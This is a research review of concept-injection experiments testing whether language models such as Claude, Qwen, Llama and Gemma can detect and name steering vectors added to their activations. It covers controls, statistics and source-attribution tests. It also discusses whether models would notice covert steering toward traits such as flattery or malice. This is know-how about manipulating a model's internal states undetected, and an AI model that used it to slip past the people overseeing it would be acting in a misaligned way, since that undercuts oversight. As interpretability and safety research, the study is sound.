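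The "all caps" vector is the only clear example of an injected style. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it at once, before it had visibly affected the model's writing, and related it to loudness or shouting. This shows that models don't always miss changes of style.

But one example cannot show how often models notice styles. Lindsey chose the prompts and the injection strength by hand, though he did not select among the model's replies and says that such examples were not especially hard to find. Capital letters are also unusually easy to notice, since nothing in an ordinary conversation about neural networks calls for them. Slight formality would be much less conspicuous. The result fits what the human research suggests, that any type of influence is easier to disown when nothing in the situation explains it.

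### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested each of Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns at every combination of layer and strength. Unlike Lindsey, they scored detection and identification separately.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
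| Detection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Correct identification, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

Detection peaked at layer 30 in both models, in the first third of the network and much earlier than in Claude. The percentages exclude garbled and off-topic replies. Lederman and Mahowald kept any setting at which at least 5% of the replies were coherent, so the excluded replies were very common at some settings. Because there were few control trials, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

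Success is much rarer when the model must both detect the injection and name the concept correctly. The LessWrong post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a null result for the same Llama model under that stricter rule. This is partly compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's finding, because in their experiments Llama usually failed to name the concept even when it reported an injection. Detection also required strong injections, and Llama detected relatively few at strengths of 3 to 6.

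Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection in these models is content-agnostic. On this view, the model first detects that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then produces a name by some other means. If steering has made "bread" likely enough, the model says "bread" and happens to be right. Otherwise it gives a default answer.

Their first piece of evidence is the wrong words the models named. Both models named "apple" more often than any other wrong word, and "dog" also ranked high, whereas a mechanism with partial access to the content should produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong words were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words.

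One obvious possible reason Qwen favored "apple" as a wrong guess is that it gives the word a probability of 97% when asked simply to "Name a word". Llama also favored "apple" as a wrong guess, but it gives the word a probability of only 0.01% in response to the same request. Lederman and Mahowald do not have an explanation for Llama's preference.

Lenient grading weakens the evidence from wrong names. The grader was told to be very lenient and to count anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so it could accept "cold" for "snow" or "food" for "hamburger". Many near misses would have counted as correct, leaving mostly unrelated words among the errors. Correct answers were still much rarer than detections at the best layers, so near misses can't have been the usual outcome. But the errors alone don't rule out that the models had partial knowledge of the content.

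The other experiments depend less on this evidence. In one, the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the user's question, so Qwen wrote its reply without further steering. It detected the injection about as often as before, but for injections at layer 50 and later, it mentioned the right concept much less often. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, stopping the injection afterward should have made less difference.

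They also recorded when each name appeared in Qwen's replies. The model often said within its first word or so that it had detected something. "Apple" and other wrong names came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. This is consistent with the model having a default answer and the continuing injection sometimes pushing it toward the correct one.

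These results concern what the model can say about an injection, but the model may contain information about the concept that doesn't reach its answer. *Latent Introspection* tested this in a smaller Qwen model by injecting one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation. The injected concept and the one the researchers recovered from the model shared 0.61 bits of information, and 1.05 bits when the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect. Identifying one of nine concepts perfectly would take about 3.2 bits, so the model carried some information about which concept was injected, but far from all of it.

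Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that the model doesn't recognize as signs of an injection. It can also make the model more likely to name a concept simply by steering it toward that concept. Their evidence that detecting an injection is separate from naming the concept is stronger than their evidence that detection involves no information about the concept at all.

### Could the models be guessing from the text?

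A model could report an injection without any access to its activations if it noticed that the text of the conversation was improbable and guessed that an injection was the reason. Lederman and Mahowald's priming experiment is relevant to this explanation because it made the text itself strange. They replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, so that the model appeared to answer the researcher's introduction by saying "Bread."

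Without an injection, neither model ever treated the stray word as evidence of one. With an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35), and its detection rate by up to 11.4 points. In Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 points for naming and 7.8 for detection.

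The result makes it unlikely that the models simply look for odd words. They could still be guessing from other features of the text, and Singh and colleagues got models to report injections by manipulating only the input.

Injection might also make the models more likely to agree to strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald first repeated Lindsey's 20 unrelated questions and found little general tendency to say yes. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" Qwen normally answered no, but it answered yes on 22.7% of injection trials, which may be connected to its tendency to mention apples.

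Other questions resembled the injection test more closely. A researcher told Qwen that it would be able to feel hands on half of the trials, then asked whether it could. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. Another version asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no when its activations were untouched, but it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies with an injection at the same layer and strength. An injection can produce false reports when the question resembles the injection test, even if it has almost no effect on plain factual questions.

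With Qwen's detection rate of 53.9% at layer 30 as the hit rate, d′ depends heavily on which control supplies the false alarms. It is about 2.2 with the 30 untouched trials, counting half a false alarm, about 1.1 with the cow question, and about 0.7 with the question about hands. Qwen's advantage therefore shrinks considerably but does not disappear, though these figures are approximate because the detection rate is an average over several strengths.

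In one test, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another model and judged whether the other model had received an injected thought. The conversation contained no evidence either way. At many layers, injecting a concept into the model doing the reading made it say yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. Its reports about itself at those layers could therefore reflect a tendency to say yes to any question about injected thoughts.

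When the injection was at some early layers, the models answered "yes" more often to questions about themselves than to questions about another model. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this as a sign that the models had direct access to their own states, but they later lost confidence in that conclusion because the gap may have come from prompt length. The prompt about another model was much longer, and Qwen also reported few injections when asked about itself in similarly long prompts. A shorter prompt about another model raised the rate of "yes" answers, though it often remained below the rate for questions about Qwen itself.

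### What content-agnostic detection would mean for traits

If a model can detect an injected vector without identifying its content, it might notice a flattery vector but guess "apple". Lindsey's scoring would not count this as a detection, so the common guess about traits could rest on errors in naming rather than failures to detect.

However, a vector's direction affects how readily a model detects it, even if the model can't identify what the vector means. Claude noticed word vectors more readily than random ones. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may respond to unusual activity only along certain directions. Flattery might lie outside those directions, or it might produce activity that looks normal in a friendly conversation.

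The experiments support scoring detection and identification separately for every vector, but they don't show whether models are worse at detecting or identifying traits than topics. Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts include "loyalty", "pride", "mercy" and "coward", but only as topics, so they can't answer this question.

### Garlic, silk and wrists

Detection rates are easier to compare between vectors that have similar effects on what the model writes. In 2026 a researcher built a prototype tool that measures both the detection rate and the effect on the model's writing for a given concept, and tried it on Gemma-3-27B with the concepts garlic, silk and wrists. The researcher wanted to find settings at which steering works but the model doesn't detect it.

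The tool tried many combinations of layer and strength. It measured the effect on behavior by prompting the model to tell a short story, describe a landscape, list ten words and describe its own thinking. A judge model compared each answer with an unsteered one and scored from 0 to 10 how much of the concept had appeared. The tool discarded settings at which the model became incoherent or answered too many simple questions incorrectly.

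The tool's "detection" score is closer to a measure of identification, as defined earlier. The tool began the model's reply with a statement that the model had detected an injected thought, and the model only had to complete the sentence with the right word. The grading was strict, so "onion" did not count for "garlic". A score of zero therefore means the model never named the concept, though it might still have noticed that something was wrong.

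The results differed greatly among the three words. For garlic, almost every setting whose effect on behavior exceeded 30% also had an identification rate above 90%. For silk, an injection at layer 29 had an effect of 48.2%, but the model never named the concept. For wrists, a few settings looked slightly promising, but the tool had tested them too few times to tell.

The silk result shows that a topic can shape a model's stories while the model fails to name it when asked. A true identification rate of several percent could produce no successes in the 30 trials of one run. The setting was also the best of many, so its advantage over garlic may be somewhat exaggerated, though the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

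The author then ran the same three words on Qwen3-32B, which correctly named the concept only once in 14,040 trials. Steering had little effect on that model's writing, at most 5.6%, so the injections may have been too weak. The comparison is therefore poor evidence on whether Qwen is worse at identification.

The author concludes from earlier research and these measurements that models show no evident pattern in which types of vector they detect. Three nouns can't support that conclusion on their own. All three are concrete topics, and the author chose them because their detection rates had differed in earlier experiments. The author has not yet used the tool to test vectors for behavior, but plans to add them.

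### Differences among topics and differences between classes

The rate at which the model identifies the injected topic differs by about 90 percentage points between garlic and silk, at settings where both clearly affect what it writes. Any average gap between topics and traits could easily be smaller. A researcher who compared garlic with flattery might conclude that models notice topics and miss traits, but might conclude the opposite after using silk instead of garlic.

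The number of vectors in each class therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that detection rates within each class have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is an assumed value but a plausible one given these results. With n vectors per class, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = 30 × √(2/n)

With three vectors per class, the standard error is about 24 points, so a real gap of 20 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 50 per class, the number Lindsey used for each of his word categories, the standard error falls to 6 points. A researcher would need about 35 vectors per class to have an 80% chance of finding a 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Running more trials with the same few vectors would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of vectors.

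Even a real difference between the averages might have limited practical use. If some topics go unnoticed as easily as silk and some traits stand out as clearly as garlic, a safety researcher could learn little from a vector's class about whether the model will notice that vector, and would have to measure it.

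## Control experiments on what the reports show

Every "yes" counts toward the detection rate, but a model could say yes because it registered a change to its activations, because its state was odd in a way it couldn't specify, or because the injection made "yes" a more likely answer to almost any question.

### What a test of introspection requires

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which means the report has to depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "my normal representation was manipulated", and not just from the state itself. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of the values in its memory and act on it, as well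 as use the values as an ordinary program does. A model that judges whether a review is positive also uses its internal states, but nobody considers this introspection.

Some experiments on self-knowledge fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. For groups based on the main direction of variation in the activations, the classifier predicted them at least as well as the model did. Other groups were based on a direction that separated ethical violations from harmless acts. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to find that direction, which made the direction meaningless,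 the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The model had probably learned what the sentences in each group had in common, which doesn't require access to its own activations.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is identical in trials with and without an injection. The dispute is over what the model detects when it reports an injection.

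### Pushing a model with words instead of vectors

In their prompt-only control, Singh and colleagues put a long run of sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" and "The key to happiness is X" before the usual explanation of the experiment. They used 32 concepts for X, from sushi and Zurich to malice and patience.

In the two-way design, the model had to say whether a thought had been injected. In the three-way design, the researchers told it that they would inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest, and the model had to say which had happened. They tried many layers and strengths and reported the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately, a choice that favors the models.

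In the two-way design, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of hits. But both also reported injections on prompt-only trials. The other three models reported an injection at these rates:

| | Untouched | Injection | Prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

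Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when text pushed it toward a concept as when a vector did. Llama-3.1-8B distinguished injected trials from untouched ones with a d′ of about 0.5, but from prompt-only trials with a d′ of only about 0.1.

The two-way design gives a model no good answer on a prompt-only trial, however. Someone has plainly tried to put a thought into its head, and the only alternative to "injection" is that nothing happened. The three-way design removes this excuse. With one version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

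| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered "injection" more often on real injections than on trials where only the prompt was manipulated, so it could distinguish the two to some extent. But on real injections it answered "prompt manipulation" almost as often as "injection", and more often than it did on the prompt-only trials. It seems to have detected that something was wrong and then more or less guessed the cause.

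Every model and wording that reproduced Lindsey's result in the two-way design failed in the three-way design. With a different wording, Llama-3.1-70B tended to answer "injection" and performed near chance, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama-3.1-8B answered "injection" on 28.9% of injected trials and 30.9% of prompt-only trials. Gemma also failed.

The results look more like what a general anomaly detector would produce. Such a detector should react to both the injection and the obsessive text, and have little basis for choosing between them, whereas a model that monitored its activations for interference should react only to the injection.

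These control results are limited evidence about whether models can sense their own internal states. The manipulated text was visible in the prompt, so a reader with no access to the model's activations could have labeled every prompt-only trial correctly. The models did not, which suggests that they handled the question badly, whether or not they could sense their own states. Llama-3.1-70B also did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, where the residual stream still mostly represents the words of the input. Adding a "sushi" vector there may be much like adding the word to the prompt, which would make the two hard to tell apart. By contrast, Claude did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

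Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. They expect that training could probably teach a model to separate the two cases, but they say that passing the three-way test still wouldn't prove second-order computation. Failing it wouldn't rule out introspection either, because a model might represent its own state accurately without knowing where that state came from, like Penfield's patient who heard an orchestra. The test therefore mainly measures source attribution.

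### Small models that say yes to anything

The anomaly account assumes that the model notices something, which may not be true of small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B using logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it picks one. The researchers measured how much injecting a vector raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" when they asked the model about an injected thought. They then injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?"

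Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The average difference between them was −0.006 logits, which is indistinguishable from zero. The injection had raised "yes" for the Moon as much as for the injected thought, so detection had nothing left to explain. (An appendix to the paper cites the same figures as evidence of genuine sensitivity, but the main text's reading fits the data far better.)

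The researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks in which a general tendency to say yes doesn't help. In sentence localization, they injected a vector into one of several neutral sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and asked the model which one. They did this for each sentence in turn, so habitually picking the first or last one gave the model no advantage. In strength comparison, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths and asked again.

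Llama-3.1-8B found the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at its best setting. A 3B model found it about 65% of the time, and the 1B model did no better than chance, which is 20%. On strength comparison with abstract concepts, three Gemma models scored between about 85% and 95%, where chance is 50%. So a model can carry usable information about an injection even when its "yes" answers are uninformative.

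This holds only in a narrow range of settings. In a second evaluation, averaged over all layers and strengths, Llama-3.1-8B found the right sentence out of ten 16.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%, and scored 44.1% on strength comparison, which is below chance. The model is also told in both tasks that an injection has taken place, so it could do well on them without ever noticing one unprompted. Training on localization raised the 1B model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%.

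### Grading the strength of an injection

In an earlier paper, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) reported that Llama-3.1-8B could detect how strong an injection was but little else. They first gave the model Lindsey's prompt and got a success rate of 20% at the best setting, the same as Claude's, but only 3.3% averaged over all settings. The success rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the model had to choose between a statement that a concept had been injected and a statement that none had, it was right at most 60% of the time. It picked the injected concept out of two options about 56% of the time and out of ten about 18%, both close to chance. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, it never identified both.

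The model did much better when asked to grade an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. At the best setting it was right 70% of the time, where chance is 25%. This is the study's most cited positive result, but it is weaker than it looks because the best setting had a fixed strength of 9, which made "moderate" the right answer on every trial. A model biased toward that word would have scored well. Across all settings the success rate was 18.3%, below chance, although the scoring also counted incoherent replies as failures. The samples were probably very small. A later version of the study lists five nouns and five abstract concepts, and if the first version used the same ten, the 70% means seven concepts and the 20% means two.

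Swapping the strengths between two sentences, as in the strength comparison task, removes the problem with "moderate". The later version used this design and again found accuracy far above chance for injections in early layers. To study how the model found an injected sentence, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions. In the next layer, the largest increase in attention from all 32 heads went to that sentence. The answer took longer to form. The researchers could read the right sentence off the model's internal state 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance.

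The model failed on injections in late layers, apparently because too few layers remained to turn the disturbance into an answer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model finds the injection with the same mechanisms it uses to process ordinary text. That would make it a fairly simple anomaly detector.

### Injection as a source of uncertainty

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes instead that the extra "yes" answers occur because an injection makes the model less certain of any answer, so a model that would otherwise firmly say no sometimes says yes. The vector is still active while the model writes, so on this account it also makes the injected word likely enough for the model to name.

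The proposal also casts doubt on the usual controls, which count how often a model says yes to an unrelated question. If a model can answer only yes or no, and Δ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", then

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

Suppose an injection raises Δ by 4. For a question such as "Is the Earth flat?", Δ might go from −10 to −6, and the probability of "yes" would rise from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a rise to notice in a few hundred trials. For a question on which the model is less sure, Δ might go from −2 to 2, and the probability of "yes" would rise from 12% to 88%. The injection would change Δ equally for both questions, but only the second would seem affected.

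Sridharan measured Δ in 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 nouns. On average, injections shifted answers to the question about an injected thought no more than answers to the factual questions. But the shift on the injected-thought question was about 4 logits larger than on the factual questions in one small Qwen model, and nearly 3 logits smaller in a larger one. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average, so the result doesn't rule out that some models detect injections.

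The best evidence for the proposal comes from reversed questions, which a model would normally answer "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. A tendency to say yes should strengthen that answer, whereas growing uncertainty should weaken it. Injections did push answers to such questions toward "no" in several models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. However, they pushed answers to the factual questions toward "yes" in one Gemma model and made one Qwen model more likely to call an injected trial a control trial. Across all the questions, a model's initial confidence still largely predicted how far an injection would move its answer.

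In another test, Sridharan injected one concept and asked about a different one. A model injected with "masquerades" said yes to "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" about as readily as a model injected with "oceans". None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This is evidence that the models could not identify the injected concept, as Lederman and Mahowald also found. They may still have detected that something was odd, since a model that detected only that would give the same result.

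Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Pulling Δ toward zero can make "yes" at most as likely as "no", yet Gemma-3-27B reported injections on 63.8% of trials after researchers removed its refusal direction. The comparison is loose because those were free-form replies. With Claude, random vectors also had to be much longer than word vectors to work, whereas the two should work about equally well if any disturbance were enough.

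A *Latent Introspection* researcher objected to leaving the vector active while the model answered, which adds noise to the logits and makes the injected word more likely. *Latent Introspection* steers the model only during an earlier part of the conversation and switches the vector off before the model reaches the question. This removes the most direct route from the vector to the word, but the model can still draw on the stored activations from that earlier part, which could also steer it toward the concept.

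### Models trained to deny having thoughts

All these accounts start from a model that would normally say no when asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" This is partly because post-training teaches many assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, so the question can prompt a denial whatever has happened to the activations.

Shiller examined the relationship between accurate answers and such denials across a wide range of models, and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. He thinks these factors can explain much of the apparent success and "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection". He does not consider the question settled, but because of these findings he wants the leading companies to show that their own models are different.

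A trained habit of denial could distort the results in either direction. It could hide a real detection. The Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* denied any injection in its replies, even though its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the last few layers. An injection might also disrupt the habit of denial, so that the model reports an injection without having detected it.

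Factual questions can't distinguish these cases, because a model's denial that the Earth is flat doesn't come from a tendency to avoid claims about its own mind. A better control is a question that the model would normally answer "no" because of that tendency, and for which "no" is still correct after the injection. Lederman and Mahowald's question about feeling hands comes close, and injections sometimes made Qwen3-235B answer "yes" to it. At least some of that model's reports of injected thoughts are therefore likely to occur because the injection disrupts its usual denials.

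Denials may also help explain why model size is a poor predictor of the results. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a null result in a very large model and raises the question of which kinds of post-training produce the ability. Part of the answer may be post-training that does not discourage a model from saying yes.

### How far larger models escape the objections

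Defenders of the original result can point out that Claude passed the yes-bias control that Llama-3.1-8B failed, and that Lederman and Mahowald's two large models largely passed it too. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* acknowledges the result for Claude and limits its criticism to small models.

However, those controls counted only answers, and the logits may have shifted without changing them. In Sridharan's tests, the logits for the factual questions did shift in Qwen3-235B, one of the models Lederman and Mahowald used. Only Anthropic could measure Claude's logits in the same way.

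*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and no single direction in the activations that could explain detection by making the model say yes. These results count against a simple yes-bias in the models it studied. They don't rule out the anomaly account, because a detector of unusual states could also depend on many directions at once.

For small models, then, a "yes" to the standard question is very weak evidence that the model detected anything. Some larger models seem to detect something, but there is little evidence that they detect an intervention in particular rather than just an unusual state.

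### Which interventions make a state odd

If the reports track how unusual the model's internal state is in its context, a vector's class matters only insofar as it affects that. Users often ask for warmth and post-training rewards it, so a warmth vector may produce activations similar to those that ordinary prompts routinely produce. In that case, even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag the intervention.

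By the same reasoning, an "evil" vector might be easier to notice than a vector for a common topic, because a model that post-training has made harmless seldom enters a malicious state. Vectors for traits that the model already shows should be the hardest to notice. Singh and colleagues treated even "malice" and "patience" as topics to talk about, so their results can't test this. A prompt-only control for a trait would have to ask the model to be patient or malicious.

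Whether a state is odd also depends on what the model can compare it with. The abstract concepts in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* included "appreciation". An earlier version of that vector came from sentences such as "You did an amazing job" minus sentences such as "You did an average job", so it was close to a flattery vector. The best localization results were broadly similar for abstract concepts and concrete nouns, which might suggest that models can notice a push toward praise as easily as a push toward a concrete noun such as "trumpets". But the model had several untouched sentences to compare with the injected one. A researcher who steers a model toward a trait usually adds the vector at every token, which leaves no untouched text for comparison. To notice the change, the model would need some representation of what its state should be.

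Trait vectors also make the yes-or-no question less reliable. An agreeable model answers yes more often and a contrarian one less often. A vector for cautious hedging might bring the yes and no logits closer together on every question, as Sridharan's account describes, simply as an ordinary effect of the trait. With vectors like these, the answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" partly measures the trait, so localization or strength comparison would be a safer test.

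## Experiments on which source a model assigns to content

A model can detect injected content but be wrong about where it came from. For example, Gemma-3-27B listed an injected concept as an object in a blank image. Several experiments test whether a model can distinguish content in its own processing from input text, objects in a picture, or words that someone else wrote in its reply.

### Text on the page and words in mind

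In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Claude a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected the vector for an unrelated word at the sentence's tokens. In separate conversations, he asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about when it read the sentence. Both prompts included the instruction "Answer immediately."

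Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and injected words. The model had to repeat the sentence word for word and identify the injected word. A judge model scored the second answer by picking the closest match from ten words, one of which was the injected word, so chance was 10%. At medium injection strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 could often do both tasks for the same pair. It did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, as in the injected-thought task. All the Claude models he tested did well above chance.

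The vector therefore doesn't simply overwrite what the model reads. Lindsey suggests that the model may use different attention heads for the two prompts, with the text coming from earlier layers and the "thought" from later ones. He doesn't find this very surprising. The result is also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately."

This experiment tests whether the model can distinguish text from internal content, but not whether it can distinguish its own internal content from content an experimenter injected. Neither prompt mentions injection. A model that answers "bread" passes the test, even though it has presented an injected word as its own association with a sentence about a clock.

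### Seeing and thinking

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked the model about both sources in one reply. They showed it an image and told it that an experimenter sometimes injects thoughts and that "an injected thought is separate from the image you are shown". The model filled in three fields: SEEN for the main object in the image, INJECTED for yes or no, and THOUGHT for a word naming the injected thought. A report counted as clean only if the model answered yes under INJECTED, named the injected concept under THOUGHT, and did not list it under SEEN.

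The researchers injected each of 150 concrete concepts, such as airplane and seahorse, only while the model wrote its reply. With a plain gray image, Gemma-3-27B gave clean reports on 34.7% of trials. The rate was 33.0% on the 100 concepts they had not used to choose the layer and strength. Gemma reported an injection on only 3 of 972 trials without one, and never in response to random vectors of the same relative strength.

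To see how often steering alone would produce the right word, the researchers injected the same vectors and asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma named the exact concept on 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about an injected thought. Steering alone therefore doesn't explain Gemma's success, but no other model did better than this baseline:

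| Model | Reports an injection | Clean report with exact word | Exact word under steering alone | Lists concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | did not follow the prompt | 48.7% |

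Even Gemma often got the source wrong. It listed the concept as visible on 0% of trials at an injection strength of 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2, and 51% at 0.4. A stronger injection made the concept more prominent in the reply but did not make it easier to recognize as injected.

Small changes to the prompt mattered as much. Without the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, clean reports fell to 10.0%, and Gemma listed the concept as visible on 65% of trials. Gemma gave no clean reports when the prompt asked for INJECTED before SEEN. It also gave none when the prompt used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's experiment, and in that case it listed the concept as visible about half the time.

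The researchers tested whether the right answer was still available inside Gemma in these cases. They found a direction at layer 45 that separated states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no", and added it while Gemma answered. With INJECTED first, clean reports rose from zero to 38.7%, so the concept had been available but unreported. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, "yes" answers rose to 39%, but clean reports reached only 2.7%. Gemma still listed the concept as something it saw, which looks like a real error about the source. However, the direction is a crude tool, since it raised false alarms to 83% with the standard prompt.

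When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's reports of an injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and its clean reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Real photographs had a similar effect. The researchers replaced the image's activations with those of a gray image at different depths and found that the interference came from information that passed from the image to the text positions between layers 15 and 25. LLaVA, however, gave more clean reports with an object in view (16.0%, up from 6.7%). Gemma's rate of clean reports hardly changed for injections at layer 33, though it was only about 8% without the object.

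One condition resembles the earlier example of injecting "bread" while a model talks about breakfast. The researchers showed Gemma a picture of an object and injected the concept of the same object. Gemma almost always said it saw the object, but it reported also thinking of it on only about 1% of trials at layer 37 and 9–13% at layer 33. The researchers conclude that Gemma treats a matching thought as part of what it sees. But the rates were 2.7% and 8.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object, so the match may have made little difference.

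The source Gemma gave for a concept also depended on where the concept was added. The researchers made visual vectors from the activations that pictures produce and added them at the image's token positions in layer 21. Gemma listed the concept as visible on 47–49% of trials and reported an injection on at most 2%. Random vectors at the same positions made it report an injection on up to 46% of trials. Gemma can therefore detect a disturbance at those positions, but it treats meaningful visual content as part of the picture. The 46% figure came from random vectors at a strength of 0.8, so part of the difference may be due to vector strength.

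The same injections changed ordinary photo captions. The researchers took 108 photographs, chose an object absent from each, and asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption. With the object's visual vector added, 87% of captions mentioned the object. None mentioned it without an injection or with a random vector. When the researchers asked whether the object was in the image, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated vectors had a similar effect. Asking the model directly can therefore fail to reveal an influence that is obvious in what it writes.

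All 150 concepts name things that could appear in a picture. A model couldn't mistake flattery for an object in a photograph, but it could attribute the flattery to something else in its context, such as the quality of the user's poem.

### Disowning a forced word

Lindsey's prefill experiment tests which source a model assigns to a word it appears to have said. Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned an unrelated word that Lindsey had put in its reply to a sentence, but it accepted the word more often if he had first injected the vector for that word at the sentence's tokens.

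Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs under three conditions: no injection, injection of the vector for the prefilled word, and injection of the vector for a different word. The last condition tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Only the matching vector clearly made the model more willing to accept the prefilled word as its own.

The model defended the word more firmly in some examples than in others. In one, it gave a plausible explanation and stood by it. In the "bread" example, it claimed that it had meant the word, gave a strange explanation and then backed down. Lindsey counted this response as acceptance because of that initial claim.

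The timing of the injection also mattered. When Lindsey injected the vector only after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the follow-up question ("Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"), the model called the word an accident about as often as it did without the injection. The injection therefore had to change the states that would have produced the word, not just activate the concept of bread while the model answered. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the injected-thoughts experiment had no effect here.

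The model could judge the word by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by consulting the prediction it had already stored. Lindsey checked that the model could still transcribe the sentence, so the injection hadn't simply changed the text as the model read it. He therefore favors the explanation that some attention heads compare the word with the stored prediction, though he hasn't identified them.

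Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in Gemma-3-27B. They showed it a picture, asked for the main object and prefilled either the right answer or an unrelated word. Gemma accepted the right answer 97% of the time and rejected the unrelated word 99% of the time. Injecting the unrelated word's concept beforehand raised acceptance of that word to at most 1.3%. They tested this kind of injection at only two layers, plus injection at the image tokens, so they may have missed an effective setting. Gemma could also check the prefilled answer against the picture, whereas Lindsey asked only for the word that came to mind, so the model's earlier state was the main evidence of what it had meant.

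### Comparing a reply with an earlier plan

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, changed the stored state without adding a steering vector. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting. They then asked it whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Post-trained models usually settle on a topic before writing the first word. If the model has settled on pizza but its answer begins "Haggis is", it could report the mismatch.

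A language model processes later tokens using information about earlier ones stored in its key-value cache. The researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". Before the swap, the model recognized a prefilled answer with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subject areas. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight subject areas tested, a mismatched cache could also make the model falsely report a prefill when it had freely chosen its own topic.

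The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when asked. This is consistent with Lindsey's finding about timing, because he added a vector to new tokens after the prefill, while G. and Lindsey changed what the model retrieved from the earlier ones.

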